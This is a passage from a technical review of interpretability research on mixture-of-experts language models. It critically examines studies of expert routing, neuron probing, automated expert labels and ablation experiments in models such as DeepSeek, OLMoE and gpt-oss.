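DeepSeek-R1 has the same architecture as V3, so it is the closest thing to a direct test of the main example. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether R1's routing depends on a word's meaning or only on the word itself. They used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, sometimes in the same sense and sometimes in different ones. They prompted the model to define the word in its context and counted the experts that the two sentences had in common in each layer.

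They ran the same test on two Mixtral models, which have far fewer experts and so more overlap by chance. Two random sets of k experts out of N share k²/N on average, which is 0.25 for R1 and 0.5 for Mixtral. The score corrects for this:

score = (observed overlap − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

If R1 used four of the same eight experts for both sentences, the score would be 3.75 / 7.75, or 0.48.

In all three models, the sentences shared more experts when the word had the same sense, and the gap was wider in the middle layers. The t statistic, which is the gap divided by its standard error, was 12.1 for R1, 11.1 for Mixtral 8x22B and 7.8 for Mixtral 8x7B. Olson and colleagues conclude that R1's routing is more sensitive to meaning than that of earlier models. The t values only weakly support this, because they measure how certain a gap is rather than its size, and because Mixtral 8x22B nearly matches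 R1 with only eight experts per layer.

The better-supported finding is that context affects routing in all three models. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found the same in gpt-oss-20b. In the first layer, the model routed "apple" to mostly the same experts in everyday text and in programming text, but in later layers there was less overlap. Neither experiment separates the effect of a word's sense from the effect of topic, because two sentences that use a word in the same sense are also more likely to be about the same topic.

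Olson and colleagues also looked for experts that specialise in ways of thinking. R1 played a game that required tuning a reactor by testing hypotheses, and they trained an SAE on the vectors entering the layer 7 router for 200,000 tokens. They picked words such as "hypothesis" and "Wait" by hand, found an SAE feature that was active on each, and listed the experts that ran most often for other words with the same feature. For the "hypothesis" feature, experts 11, 15, 81, 89 and 90 ran most often for every word shown, including "scientific" and "analyzing".

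They infer that experts specialise by thought process, but their appendix suggests that experts 11 and 15 may simply have run often throughout the game's text. Both are also among the top five for "UUID" and "559", and expert 15 is among the top five for "floor" and "walls". To rule out this explanation, we would need to know how often each expert ran overall, and whether it ran more often during reasoning steps than elsewhere.

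### Experts that serve every subject

Experts that run on almost every input make routes harder to interpret. DeepSeek's designs include shared experts partly so that the routed ones don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that some routed experts do general work anyway. They tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a smaller predecessor of V3 that runs six of 64 routed experts per layer plus two shared ones.

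The study grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains. For each domain, it averaged each expert's routing weight at the last token of each question and ranked the experts by that average. Experts that ranked in the top six (top eight in two of the models) in more than 80% of the domains were candidates for a "standing committee". The committee consisted of the candidates that best combined a high average rank with a stable rank across domains.

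Every layer had a committee of one to five experts. The lists of top experts for two domains overlapped by 87% on average, measured as for the maths solutions. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the four-member committee received 70.5% of the routing weight, only slightly more than the 67% that four of the six selected experts would get if all six had equal weights. It matters more that the same experts ran for law, maths and biology.

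The choice of the last token may explain much of this. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, and the model is then about to produce an answer letter, whatever the subject. We would therefore expect similar vectors at that token, and similar experts as a result.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages. They again found small committees, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers for which they list both committees, the exam committees have 32 members in total, and only eight of these are also in the same layer's web-text committee. Six layers have no member in common. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one member in total, so a few experts seem to be used for both kinds of text. The others may be general only within exam questions.

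In the OLMoE and Qwen3 logs, words such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly went to committee experts across domains, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts. This resembles the older finding that Mixtral's routing follows syntax. The choice of expert may therefore depend more on an article or a question word than on the subject of the text.

### One domain per expert, or many

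Lasy and colleagues expected routers to send unrelated topics to the same expert, and tested whether they do. They divided text into micro-domains, which are narrow topics, constructions or formats. Anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, for example, are micro-domains of medicine. The domain specialisation hypothesis is that an expert handles related micro-domains, such as these three, while the superposed specialisation hypothesis is that it handles unrelated ones.

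They expect unrelated collections for two reasons. Topics that seldom occur together interfere less, so one expert can in effect carry out several separate computations. Load balancing over small batches also spreads each subject over many experts. The load-balancing argument is weaker for OLMoE, which was trained on batches of 4 million tokens, enough to cover many subjects. It would still apply if the training software balanced smaller portions of each batch separately. OpenAI hasn't reported the batch size for gpt-oss.

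To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues needed to find out which features of a text make an expert run. Their method, RouterInterp, starts with an SAE trained on the residual stream. For each expert and token, it calculates a margin:

margin = the expert's score − the k-th highest score among the other experts

An expert's margin is its router score minus the k-th highest score among the other experts, and the expert runs if the margin is positive. In gpt-oss-20b, where k = 4, suppose the other experts' four highest scores are 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.6. An expert with a score of 1.9 has a margin of 0.3 and runs. If one SAE feature contributed 0.5 to that margin, the margin without it would be −0.2 and the expert would not have run.

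RouterInterp estimates each feature's contribution as its activation times the gradient of the margin along the feature's direction. It keeps only the positive contributions, averages them over tokens that used the expert, and subtracts their average over tokens that didn't. This favours features that matter specifically when the expert runs. Each feature can belong to only one expert.

The researchers took the 20 top features for each expert. A language model described each feature from the passages where it was most active, and software sorted all the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert served one coherent domain, they argue, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If the features were random, they would fall into this many clusters on average:

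50 · (1 − (49/50)²⁰) = 16.6

The actual averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, each in the deepest layer tested. The experts are more coherent than random collections but cover far more than one cluster. OLMoE's figure is almost as high as gpt-oss-20b's, so small training batches are probably not the main cause, at least if the software balanced OLMoE's load over whole batches.

However, a single cluster is a very strict standard. Both models run an eighth of their experts per token, so under an even load each expert processes an eighth of all tokens. If the 50 clusters were equally common in text, even an expert limited to closely related topics would have to cover about six of them. The measured values lie roughly halfway between six and the random value. This is still evidence against experts having one coherent domain, but it is weaker than a comparison with one cluster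 suggests.

By the same reasoning, experts in DeepSeek-V3 could be narrower. Each routed expert processes only one token in 32 on average, so one or two of the 50 clusters could supply all its tokens. Lasy and colleagues tested no model larger than gpt-oss-20b and none with shared experts, so we can't assume that V3's experts are as mixed as the ones they tested.

### Predicting and describing routes

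Routing can be predictable even when no single topic explains it. Lasy and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each expert to predict which tokens would be routed to it. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers that used only the current token had an F1 score of 0.30, and adding the previous token raised this to 0.36. Classifiers that used SAE features scored 0.73. In OLMoE, the current token alone gave 0.56 and SAE features gave 0.74, so OLMoE's routing depends more on the current token than gpt-oss-20b's does.

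Good predictions need many features at once. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the score was 0.28 with one active feature per token and 0.79 with all 128. The quality of the SAE also matters. In layer 16, where the SAE rebuilt the model's vectors least accurately, its features scored 0.44, while the same number of ordinary residual-stream coordinates scored 0.56. The SAEs also read the residual stream before the layer's attention block, whereas the router reads it afterwards, so the classifiers have no direct access to the information that block adds from other tokens.

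RouterInterp then turns the features into a written description. For each of an expert's top 45 features, it gives a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, passages where the feature was active, some where the expert ran and some where it didn't. The model then writes one description of all the patterns it finds. One randomly chosen expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code, formulas and legal citations, to the last part of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. Another responds to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

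To score a description, another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads 15 passages in which the expert processed the highlighted tokens and 85 in which the expert never ran. For each passage, it judges whether any highlighted token fits the description in context. Two people who did a version of this task agreed with each other on 81% of examples, and the model agreed with people on 86%, so it is a reasonable substitute for a human judge.

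| Basis for predicting which passages used an expert | gpt-oss-20b (F1) | OLMoE (F1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| RouterInterp description | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Description by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp does clearly better than the alternatives, but its descriptions still predict individual routing choices poorly. On gpt-oss-20b, a judge using descriptions from one version of the method found 64% of the passages that used a given expert, and 47% of the passages it picked were correct. If 15 out of 100 passages used the expert, the judge would find about 10 of them and wrongly pick about 11 others.

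Predicting which experts will run for a single token is probably even harder. An average expert runs for one token in eight, so a long passage in which it never runs is unusual and may be easy to distinguish from other passages.

Longer descriptions score better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to the description and only 0.03 to the score. A description that fully predicted the routing might be too long for anyone to use.

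### Selection, effect and function

A routing log can be useful even when people can't interpret the experts in it. It shows exactly which parameters a token skipped, and it can reveal that the model processed two prompts differently. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that routers in several models gave less decisive scores to texts whose words had been shuffled or reversed, so the scores could help flag unusual input. They also cite security research in which expert selections leaked information about users' queries.

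Explaining an output requires more than routing records, because an expert can run without having much effect. Herbst and colleagues write that selection gives an expert "the opportunity to process the token". Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing statistics indicate which experts matter. They calculated four statistics for each expert: how often it ran, its average gate weight when it ran, the average size of its output, and the variability of its output. At 200 token positions per test, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic and, in a separate run, the one that ranked lowest. They then compared how much each removal worsened the model's prediction of the next token.

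None of the four statistics reliably predicted which experts would do more damage when removed, in any of 60 tests covering five layers each of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and an older Qwen model. The samples were too small to rule out weak relationships. The gate weight for the specific token did no better, except in OLMoE's last layer, where it had a small but clear relationship with the damage.

Many of the experts a router selects have little effect on the prediction. In the OLMoE layers that Engmann and colleagues tested, all between layers 0 and 9, removing seven of the eight active experts at a position lowered the probability of the correct next token by only about 8% on average. The routing log for such a layer still lists all eight experts. *What Gets Activated* also found very uneven effects across experts and layers in Mixtral and in DeepSeek and Qwen models.

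Even when an expert affects the output, we can't infer what it computes from the topic it is most often used for. An expert that runs often on maths texts might respond to digits, brackets, numbered steps or the word "let". Comparing the same tokens in different kinds of text can rule out some of these, but it only narrows down when the expert runs. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens with similar content or tokens that need similar processing. In the second case, diodes and bruises might share an expert because they need the same operation, and a list of topics wouldn't show that connection.

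Names such as "the maths expert" or "the Spanish expert" can also mislead by implying that an expert handles only one task. Lasy and colleagues mention successful work on experts that favour particular languages, on models that still write good code after losing half their experts, and on small groups of experts that control whether a model refuses a request. They point out that such results show that an expert takes part in a task, but not that it does nothing else. An expert that often runs for Spanish may still run mostly on other text, so its appearance in a log is weak evidence that the model was processing Spanish.

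## Tests of how readable neurons and experts are

Routing logs record when an expert runs, but researchers have to examine the activations inside it to find out what it computes. Herbst and colleagues did this in released MoE models and compared the results with dense models. They concluded that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than dense neurons, and that most whole experts can each be described in one sentence. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that most neurons are readable in both kinds of model. If so, MoE models have little advantage at the level of single neurons.

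### Probing for concepts in single neurons

Herbst and colleagues used k-sparse probing, which tests how many neurons a simple classifier needs to detect a concept. Take the concept "inside a superscript" in LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents. The researchers collect tokens that are inside a superscript and tokens that aren't. For each neuron j in a layer or expert, they compare its average activation hⱼ on the two sets:

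aⱼ = | mean of hⱼ with the concept − mean of hⱼ without it |

They keep the k neurons with the largest differences and train a logistic regression on them. This classifier multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(concept) = sigmoid(w₁h₁ + … + wₖhₖ + b)

With k = 1, the classifier can only set a threshold on one neuron. If it still works well, the layer has a neuron that tracks the concept. If it works well only with 32 or 64 neurons, the information is spread across many neurons.

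The study covered six dense and six MoE models and 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX, 20 elements of programming code and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept. They trained the classifiers on three quarters of the tokens and calculated the F1 score on the rest. They did this for every layer of each dense model and every expert of each MoE model, with k between 1 and 64, and reported the best result.

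MoE models did better than dense models in all four groups of concepts, and the gap was widest at k = 1. A single expert neuron often scored nearly perfectly, while single neurons in dense models did badly on some concepts.

Most of the comparisons paired models with similar numbers of active parameters, so the MoE models were larger in total. To check whether size explained the result, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, with the dense model OLMo-7B. OLMoE scored clearly higher, even though OLMo-7B uses seven times as many parameters per token. The researchers call this strong evidence that sparse routing, rather than capacity, is the cause. However, the two models also differ in their number of neurons. OLMoE has about 1.05 million (1,024 experts with 1,024 neurons each), while OLMo-7B has about 350,000 (32 layers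 with 11,008 neurons each).

Scores were also higher in sparser MoE models. Mixtral did better than the dense models but worse than the much sparser Qwen3-30B-A3B. Mixtral differs from the others in more than sparsity, though. The researchers ran it at 8-bit precision and the other models at 16-bit, and its experts may have started as copies of a dense model.

DeepSeek-V3 was too large for the researchers' hardware, but they expect the findings to hold for it. Its routing is sparser than that of any model they tested.

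### How sorting and searching raise the scores

A probe of an expert uses only the tokens that the router sent to that expert, while a probe of a dense layer uses all 5,000. Herbst and colleagues chose this deliberately, and acknowledge that the router has already acted as a "coarse filter". The choice is reasonable for explaining an output, because an expert never processes the other tokens and anyone running the model can look up the route. But a high score reflects the router's sorting as well as the neuron, and Herbst and colleagues attribute it to the neuron.

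The filter can also change the balance between tokens with and without the concept. If the router sends an expert nine nouns for every token of another kind, a classifier that labels every token a noun gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron. On the balanced tokens given to the dense model, the same classifier would get 0.67. Herbst and colleagues don't mention rebalancing the tokens after the filter. Inflated scores would be high even at k = 1, and the dense models' scores would move closer to them as k increased. This is the pattern Herbst and colleagues found.

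In a LessWrong post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how selective neurons are, meaning how few distinct tokens account for a neuron's strongest activations. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. The group then sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors, instead of the router. In two MoE models, the neurons looked almost as selective as before. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from measuring neurons on a group of similar tokens, which k-means can produce without a router. Selectivity isn't the same as a probe's score, so the check doesn't show how much of Herbst and colleagues' gap would remain.

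Choosing the best result also favours MoE models, because the researchers pick from 1,024 experts for OLMoE but only 32 layers for OLMo-7B. At k = 1, the formula for aⱼ selects one neuron per layer or expert, and it can select a poor one. A neuron that averages 5 with the concept and 3 without it is selected over one that averages 1 and 0, even if the first neuron's values overlap between the two sets and the second neuron's values separate them perfectly. One poor selection hardly matters among OLMoE's 1,024, but it matters more among OLMo-7B's 32, where a neuron that separates the sets well can go untested because a noisier neuron in its layer has a larger difference.

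Chance adds to the experts' advantage. Each expert processes fewer tokens than a dense layer, so its measured score is less precise, and the best of many imprecise scores tends to be too high. The table shows how large this effect could be if every probe had a true accuracy of 80%, experts received equal shares of the tokens, and the errors of different probes were independent.

| Model | Layers or experts searched | Test tokens for each | Expected accuracy of the best probe |
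|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 313 | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

This calculation gives the same order as the study, with the dense model lowest and the sparsest model highest, even though all the models in it are equally readable. The true bias is probably smaller, because probes in different layers share many of their test tokens, so their errors aren't independent, and because a probe that is much better than the others would score highest without luck. Still, the trend with sparsity can't count as evidence until someone separates it from the effect of search size. DeepSeek-V3 would be an even harder case, with 14,848 routed experts and about 39 test tokens for each.

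The researchers could easily add two controls. They could cut each dense layer into blocks of 1,024 neurons, give each block a similar group of tokens chosen by k-means, and search the blocks as they searched the experts. They could also pick the best probe on one set of tokens and score it on another. The appendices list the models, concepts and prompts but describe neither control.

Even a perfect score at k = 1 wouldn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic, because the neuron could still respond to other concepts. For example, a neuron that responds to both digits and river names would pass the test for digits, because river names are too rare among the other tokens to cause many errors. Nearly all the concepts tested are about grammar or formatting, so the results may not apply to neurons that represent facts or topics.

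Yang and colleagues' chess models support the same ranking, but their MoE model also had more neurons to choose from. Based on both studies, we can probably find a dedicated neuron for a given concept more often in an MoE model, but neither study shows that a typical expert neuron is easier to interpret than a typical dense one.

### One-sentence labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons each track one concept and the router sends it related tokens, the whole expert may have a describable job. Herbst and colleagues tested this idea by labelling every expert in 14 layers of three MoE models, nearly 1,100 experts in total. They first needed examples of each expert at work. Since an expert can run without adding much, they ranked tokens by the gate weight times the length of the expert's output vector:

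strength = gᵢ ‖Eᵢ(x)‖

They took 32-token passages from the Pile, totalling 2 million tokens, and for each expert kept the 40 passages in which it was most active at any single token. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read 20 of these, along with the three tokens that the expert's output most favoured at its strongest moments, according to the logit lens. The model then wrote a label of three to 12 words. To score the label, the same model judged whether the label fit 20 new passages, ten from the expert's top 40 and ten from other experts in the layer.

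Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and many in Qwen3-30B-A3B scored above 0.9. A label about closing braces in LaTeX formulas had a perfect score for one expert in the last layer of OLMoE. Another expert promotes words from role-playing games, such as "raid", "dungeon" and "spell". An expert in ERNIE, a model from Baidu, is active on words such as "and" in "boots and the like" and promotes "like" or "alike" as the continuation.

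An F1 score of 0.8 is easier to reach than it sounds. Lasy and colleagues point out that always answering yes would score 0.67 on this test. A label that fitted all ten of the expert's passages and five of the ten from other experts would score exactly 0.8.

Many labels are vague. In layer 4 of ERNIE, 22 of the 64 labels begin with "mid-word", "sub-word" or a similar phrase. One expert's label is "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms", and another's is "Mid-word tokens within technical terms, URLs, and proper nouns". Someone who knew only these labels couldn't tell which expert had run. Herbst and colleagues didn't label groups of neurons from a dense model, so we don't know what score such groups would get.

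A label can pass the test and still identify the wrong property. For an expert in layer 9 of OLMoE, a label about names from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African ones, scored 0.88. On closer inspection, the researchers found that the expert responds to fragments such as "iy", "az" and "awa" and favours other fragments that look similar. They concluded that it detects patterns of letters rather than meaning. The label scored well because those patterns are common in transliterated names. An auditor who relied on the label might wrongly conclude that the model has an expert for ethnicity.

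Some labels failed because they described a real pattern in some of the 20 examples that covered only part of what the expert did, so the scorer rejected the rest. The label for one OLMoE expert specified verbs of "achievement and overcoming", probably because words like "defeat" and "prevail" stood out in the examples, but the expert also processed ordinary verbs such as "pull", "call" and "raise". All the passages that the scorer accepted were correct, but it found only one in ten of the expert's passages, for an F1 score of 0.18.

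### From labels to predicted words

Labels describe when an expert has a strong effect, so the researchers also used trigger and target words to test whether 30 OLMoE experts push the prediction in the direction their labels imply. Gemini wrote the test sentences from the labels alone, and the researchers checked them by hand. For the role-playing expert, one sentence was "The boss has a high resistance to physical", with "damage" as the target.

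Herbst and colleagues found that the router left an expert out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts, and they present this as evidence of selectivity. But OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts, so it would leave out a randomly chosen expert 87.5% of the time. The tested experts therefore ran 20% of the time on unrelated sentences, more than the 12.5% average across all experts. The useful evidence comes from the matching sentences, where the router selected the experts far more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. This shows that the labels help predict when an expert will run, at least on short sentences designed to fit them.

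Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing a bracket, rather than in broad subjects or particular tokens. In a summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, they write that this "settles a long-running debate". Besides the labels, they rely on a specialisation score. They grouped similar tokens in OLMoE's vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters, and compared each expert's distribution over the clusters with the average for its layer. A score of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. They calculated the score separately for the tokens an expert receives and the tokens its output favours.

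| OLMoE expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Favoured, 10 clusters | Favoured, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LaTeX braces (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Name fragments (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

In the late layers, scores for favoured tokens are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. The researchers take this as strong evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks, since an expert in a broad subject should already stand out with ten clusters. But this kind of score nearly always rises as the clusters get smaller, because merging two clusters can hide a difference between an expert and its layer but can never create one. An expert that favoured biology vocabulary in general would also score higher with 5,000 clusters. The researchers subtract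 the score that a random expert would get, which corrects for small samples but not for this effect.

The difference between received and favoured tokens is more convincing. The role-playing expert mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", so from a routing log it would seem to handle function words. Its connection to games appears only in its output. The name-fragment expert is the reverse, with distinctive input and varied output. If we looked only at the tokens experts receive, or only at their output, we would therefore miss the function of some of them.

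### Goodfire's case that dense neurons are readable too

The advantage that Herbst and colleagues claim for MoE models depends on dense neurons being hard to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Goodfire's Cammarata that is subtitled a working hypothesis, disputes this. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because they can have different meanings. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the improvement to better tools and newer models.

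Cammarata writes that dense and MoE models "seem roughly similar", and reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3. This is an overall judgement rather than a matched comparison like the one between OLMoE and OLMo-7B. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job and on whether a researcher includes weaker activations. One neuron in the essay responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. With the weaker activations included, the neuron could be described as having one broad job or several related ones.

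The essay also challenges the theory behind the MoE advantage. Elhage and colleagues expected the extra neurons in MoE models to reduce superposition, but Cammarata argues that networks with too few neurons don't combine unrelated concepts. Among image models, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures in language models to neurons extending what they respond to. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself". If this is right, neurons in an MoE model would have narrower meanings than those in a dense model, but not purer ones. A narrow concept would then be more likely to have its own neuron, which would fit the probing results.

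In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained transformer to use superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The argument is theoretical, and Linsefors presents it as a current belief. Dense and MoE models both have a residual stream that every layer shares, so routing wouldn't remove the superposition there.

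Evidence from a dense model also suggests that neurons can look less coherent than they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the fourth Gospel. The questions seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time.

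### Weak activations and the texts used for testing

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more detailed measurements, all on the MoE model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model runs eight routed experts per layer for each token, with 512 neurons in each expert. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of these activations to zero for every token, leaving 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Someone explaining a prediction could therefore ignore most of the active expert neurons with little effect on accuracy, on average.

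The researchers also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They found that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the others. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It also predicted the neuron's activation on each token. When the researchers replaced the neuron's activations with these predictions, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it, counting only strong activations.

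Random text makes the 95% easier to achieve. A neuron for Colorado will rarely fire in a random passage, so even the description "American places" would be enough to tell most of the passages apart. Comparing passages about Colorado with passages about Utah or New Mexico would be a stricter test. Still, a vague description would do poorly on the simulation test, which involves predicting how strongly the neuron fires on each token.

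inneratom-ai object that Goodfire's test left the shared expert untouched. If it is the same size as a routed expert, the test kept 832 of 4,608 active neurons per layer, which matches the group's figure of about 18%. When they ranked the shared and routed neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. This is still a small share, but half as large again as the 7.8% that Goodfire's figure implies.

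They then applied the same limit to 23 open models, 17 of them dense. In dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000 per token, and the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. The 12% for Qwen3.6 is lower than either, but the models differ in too many ways for us to attribute the difference to routing. The absolute numbers matter more for explaining an output, because nobody could read 286,000 neuron descriptions to understand one token, even if each description were clear.

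In another reply on LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that descriptions are most valuable in unfamiliar situations, where models may do something unexpected, and asks for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass safety rules, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The suggested standard is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The concern about the choice of texts also applies to Herbst and colleagues, who took their labelling examples from the Pile. A label that works on web pages and scientific papers may fail on the unusual prompts that people most want to explain.

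### Why one expert can have a short label and many features

Lasy and colleagues found that the features associated with an expert's selection covered about 11 unrelated clusters on average, while Herbst and colleagues described most experts in a sentence each. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of examples. The choice of models can't be the only cause, because both studies included OLMoE.

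An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens that Herbst and colleagues used. Their method keeps only the 40 passages where the expert has its strongest effect. Suppose that 1% of the expert's tokens are LaTeX brackets and that its effect is strongest on them. Those 2,500 tokens would be more than enough to fill all 40 places, so the other 99% would never reach the model that writes the label. They wouldn't reach the scorer either, because the ten positive test passages come from the same 40. The label "closes LaTeX brackets" would then get a high score even if the expert did something else on most of its tokens.

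Lasy and colleagues instead scored descriptions on any passages with tokens that the router had sent to the expert, whether the expert's effect was strong or weak. On this test, the scores for Herbst and colleagues' method fell to 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the descriptions were so narrow that they scored zero.

Part of the drop comes from testing on a larger share of passages that don't belong to the expert. A label that fits 80% of an expert's passages and 20% of the others has an F1 score of 0.80 if there are ten of each. With 15 of the expert's passages and 85 others, as in the test by Lasy and colleagues, the same label scores 0.55 because it has more chances for false alarms. The rest of the drop comes from a wider range of passages and a stricter scorer. Lasy and colleagues' scorer rejected a passage if the highlighted token merely resembled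 the description, while Herbst and colleagues' accepted a rough fit. The two studies also used different language models to write and score the descriptions, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change mattered.

Choosing the top examples by a different measure doesn't solve the problem. When Lasy and colleagues ranked gpt-oss-20b's passages by router score instead of strength, the descriptions scored 0.42, only a little better than the 0.38 from ranking by strength. The descriptions were too broad: they fitted 81% of the expert's passages, but only 30% of the passages they picked out had used the expert. Grouping the examples by SAE feature worked better because it gave the writer examples of each of the expert's uses, including the less prominent ones.

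Whether the short label is good enough depends on how much the weaker effects matter. Tigges and colleagues' results suggest that a model depends mainly on strong activations, which would favour short labels. But they kept the strongest 7.8% of the expert activations for each token, while Herbst and colleagues' 40 moments are about 0.016% of the tokens an average OLMoE expert processes. The two percentages count different things, so they can't be compared directly, but an expert could still have many important effects too weak to be among the top 40.

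For a single output, a researcher can compare the expert's strength on the token with its strength in the passages the label was based on. If the values are similar, the label is a reasonable guess about what the expert did. If the expert was much weaker on this token, the label may describe something else the expert does, and the researcher would need to examine its neurons or features directly.

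## What happens when experts, neurons or attention heads are removed

To test whether a model needs a neuron or an expert for a given output, researchers switch that part off and run the model again. An accurate description of the part doesn't show whether the model needs it. In one comparison, an MoE model recalled facts far better than a dense model after parts of each were switched off. But the two models differed in more than routing, so routing may not explain the gap. An expert may also have produced the original answer even if the model can still give that answer without it.

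Some of these experiments mix frozen and live routing. When the software skips an expert, no other expert replaces it in that layer, but routers in later layers receive a changed vector and can choose different experts.

### Scoring neurons during training

*Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMoE-1B-7B with the dense model OLMo-7B at many points during training. It used 906 word pairs in 12 relations, including countries and their capitals, adjectives and their opposites, and occupations and the gender people associate with them. For each pair, the models had to complete a prompt such as "The capital of Canada is the city of".

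To find the neurons that mattered, they used a score called Gated-LPI, for log-probability increase:

I(v) = log p(w | x + g·m·v) − log p(w | x)

Here w is the correct answer, x is the residual stream before the neuron adds anything, v is the fixed vector the neuron writes, m is the neuron's activation and g is its expert's gate weight, which is 1 in a dense model. If a neuron raises the probability of "Ottawa" from 10% to 12%, its score is log(0.12/0.10), or 0.18. This is a frozen-route measure, meaning it is calculated with the route held fixed, and neurons score zero if their expert didn't run. Like a direct share, the score leaves out the neuron's effects through later layers.

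Between one checkpoint and the next, some neurons' importance scores rise. The 1% of neurons whose scores rose most accounted for 48.9% of the total rise in OLMoE and 26.4% in OLMo. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that the MoE model builds a small core of important neurons and keeps reinforcing it. They call the rises "positive updates", by which they mean changes in importance, not steps of the training algorithm.

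Part of the difference comes from routing. OLMoE runs an eighth of its experts per token, so seven eighths of its neurons score zero on any one prompt. The top 1% of all its neurons is therefore as many as 8% of those that ran. Even if importance were equally concentrated among the running neurons of both models, OLMoE's top 1% would account for a larger share of total importance than the other model's.

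The evidence that the core persists is better, because it compares the same stretch of training in both models. Between 100,000 and 600,000 steps, roughly 40% of OLMoE's top neurons were still in the top 1% at the next checkpoint, compared with about 12% in OLMo. Wang, Li and colleagues also say that OLMoE settles within 100,000 steps, but this is true only of how importance is divided among layers. At 200,000 steps, about 70% of OLMoE's top neurons had changed since the previous checkpoint. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that neurons in OLMoE and two other MoE families kept changing rank throughout pre-training, while the ranking of whole experts looked stable.

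### Masking heads and neurons in OLMoE and OLMo

Wang, Li and colleagues then masked the parts with the highest scores and measured recall, the share of prompts whose correct answer was among the ten most likely tokens. They don't state whether the routers could choose again during masking. The table gives the average drop in recall across the training checkpoints.

| Masked parts | OLMoE (MoE) | OLMo (dense) |
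|---|---:|---:|
| The most important attention head | 0.06% | 16.5% |
| The ten most important attention heads | 9.4% | 50.4% |
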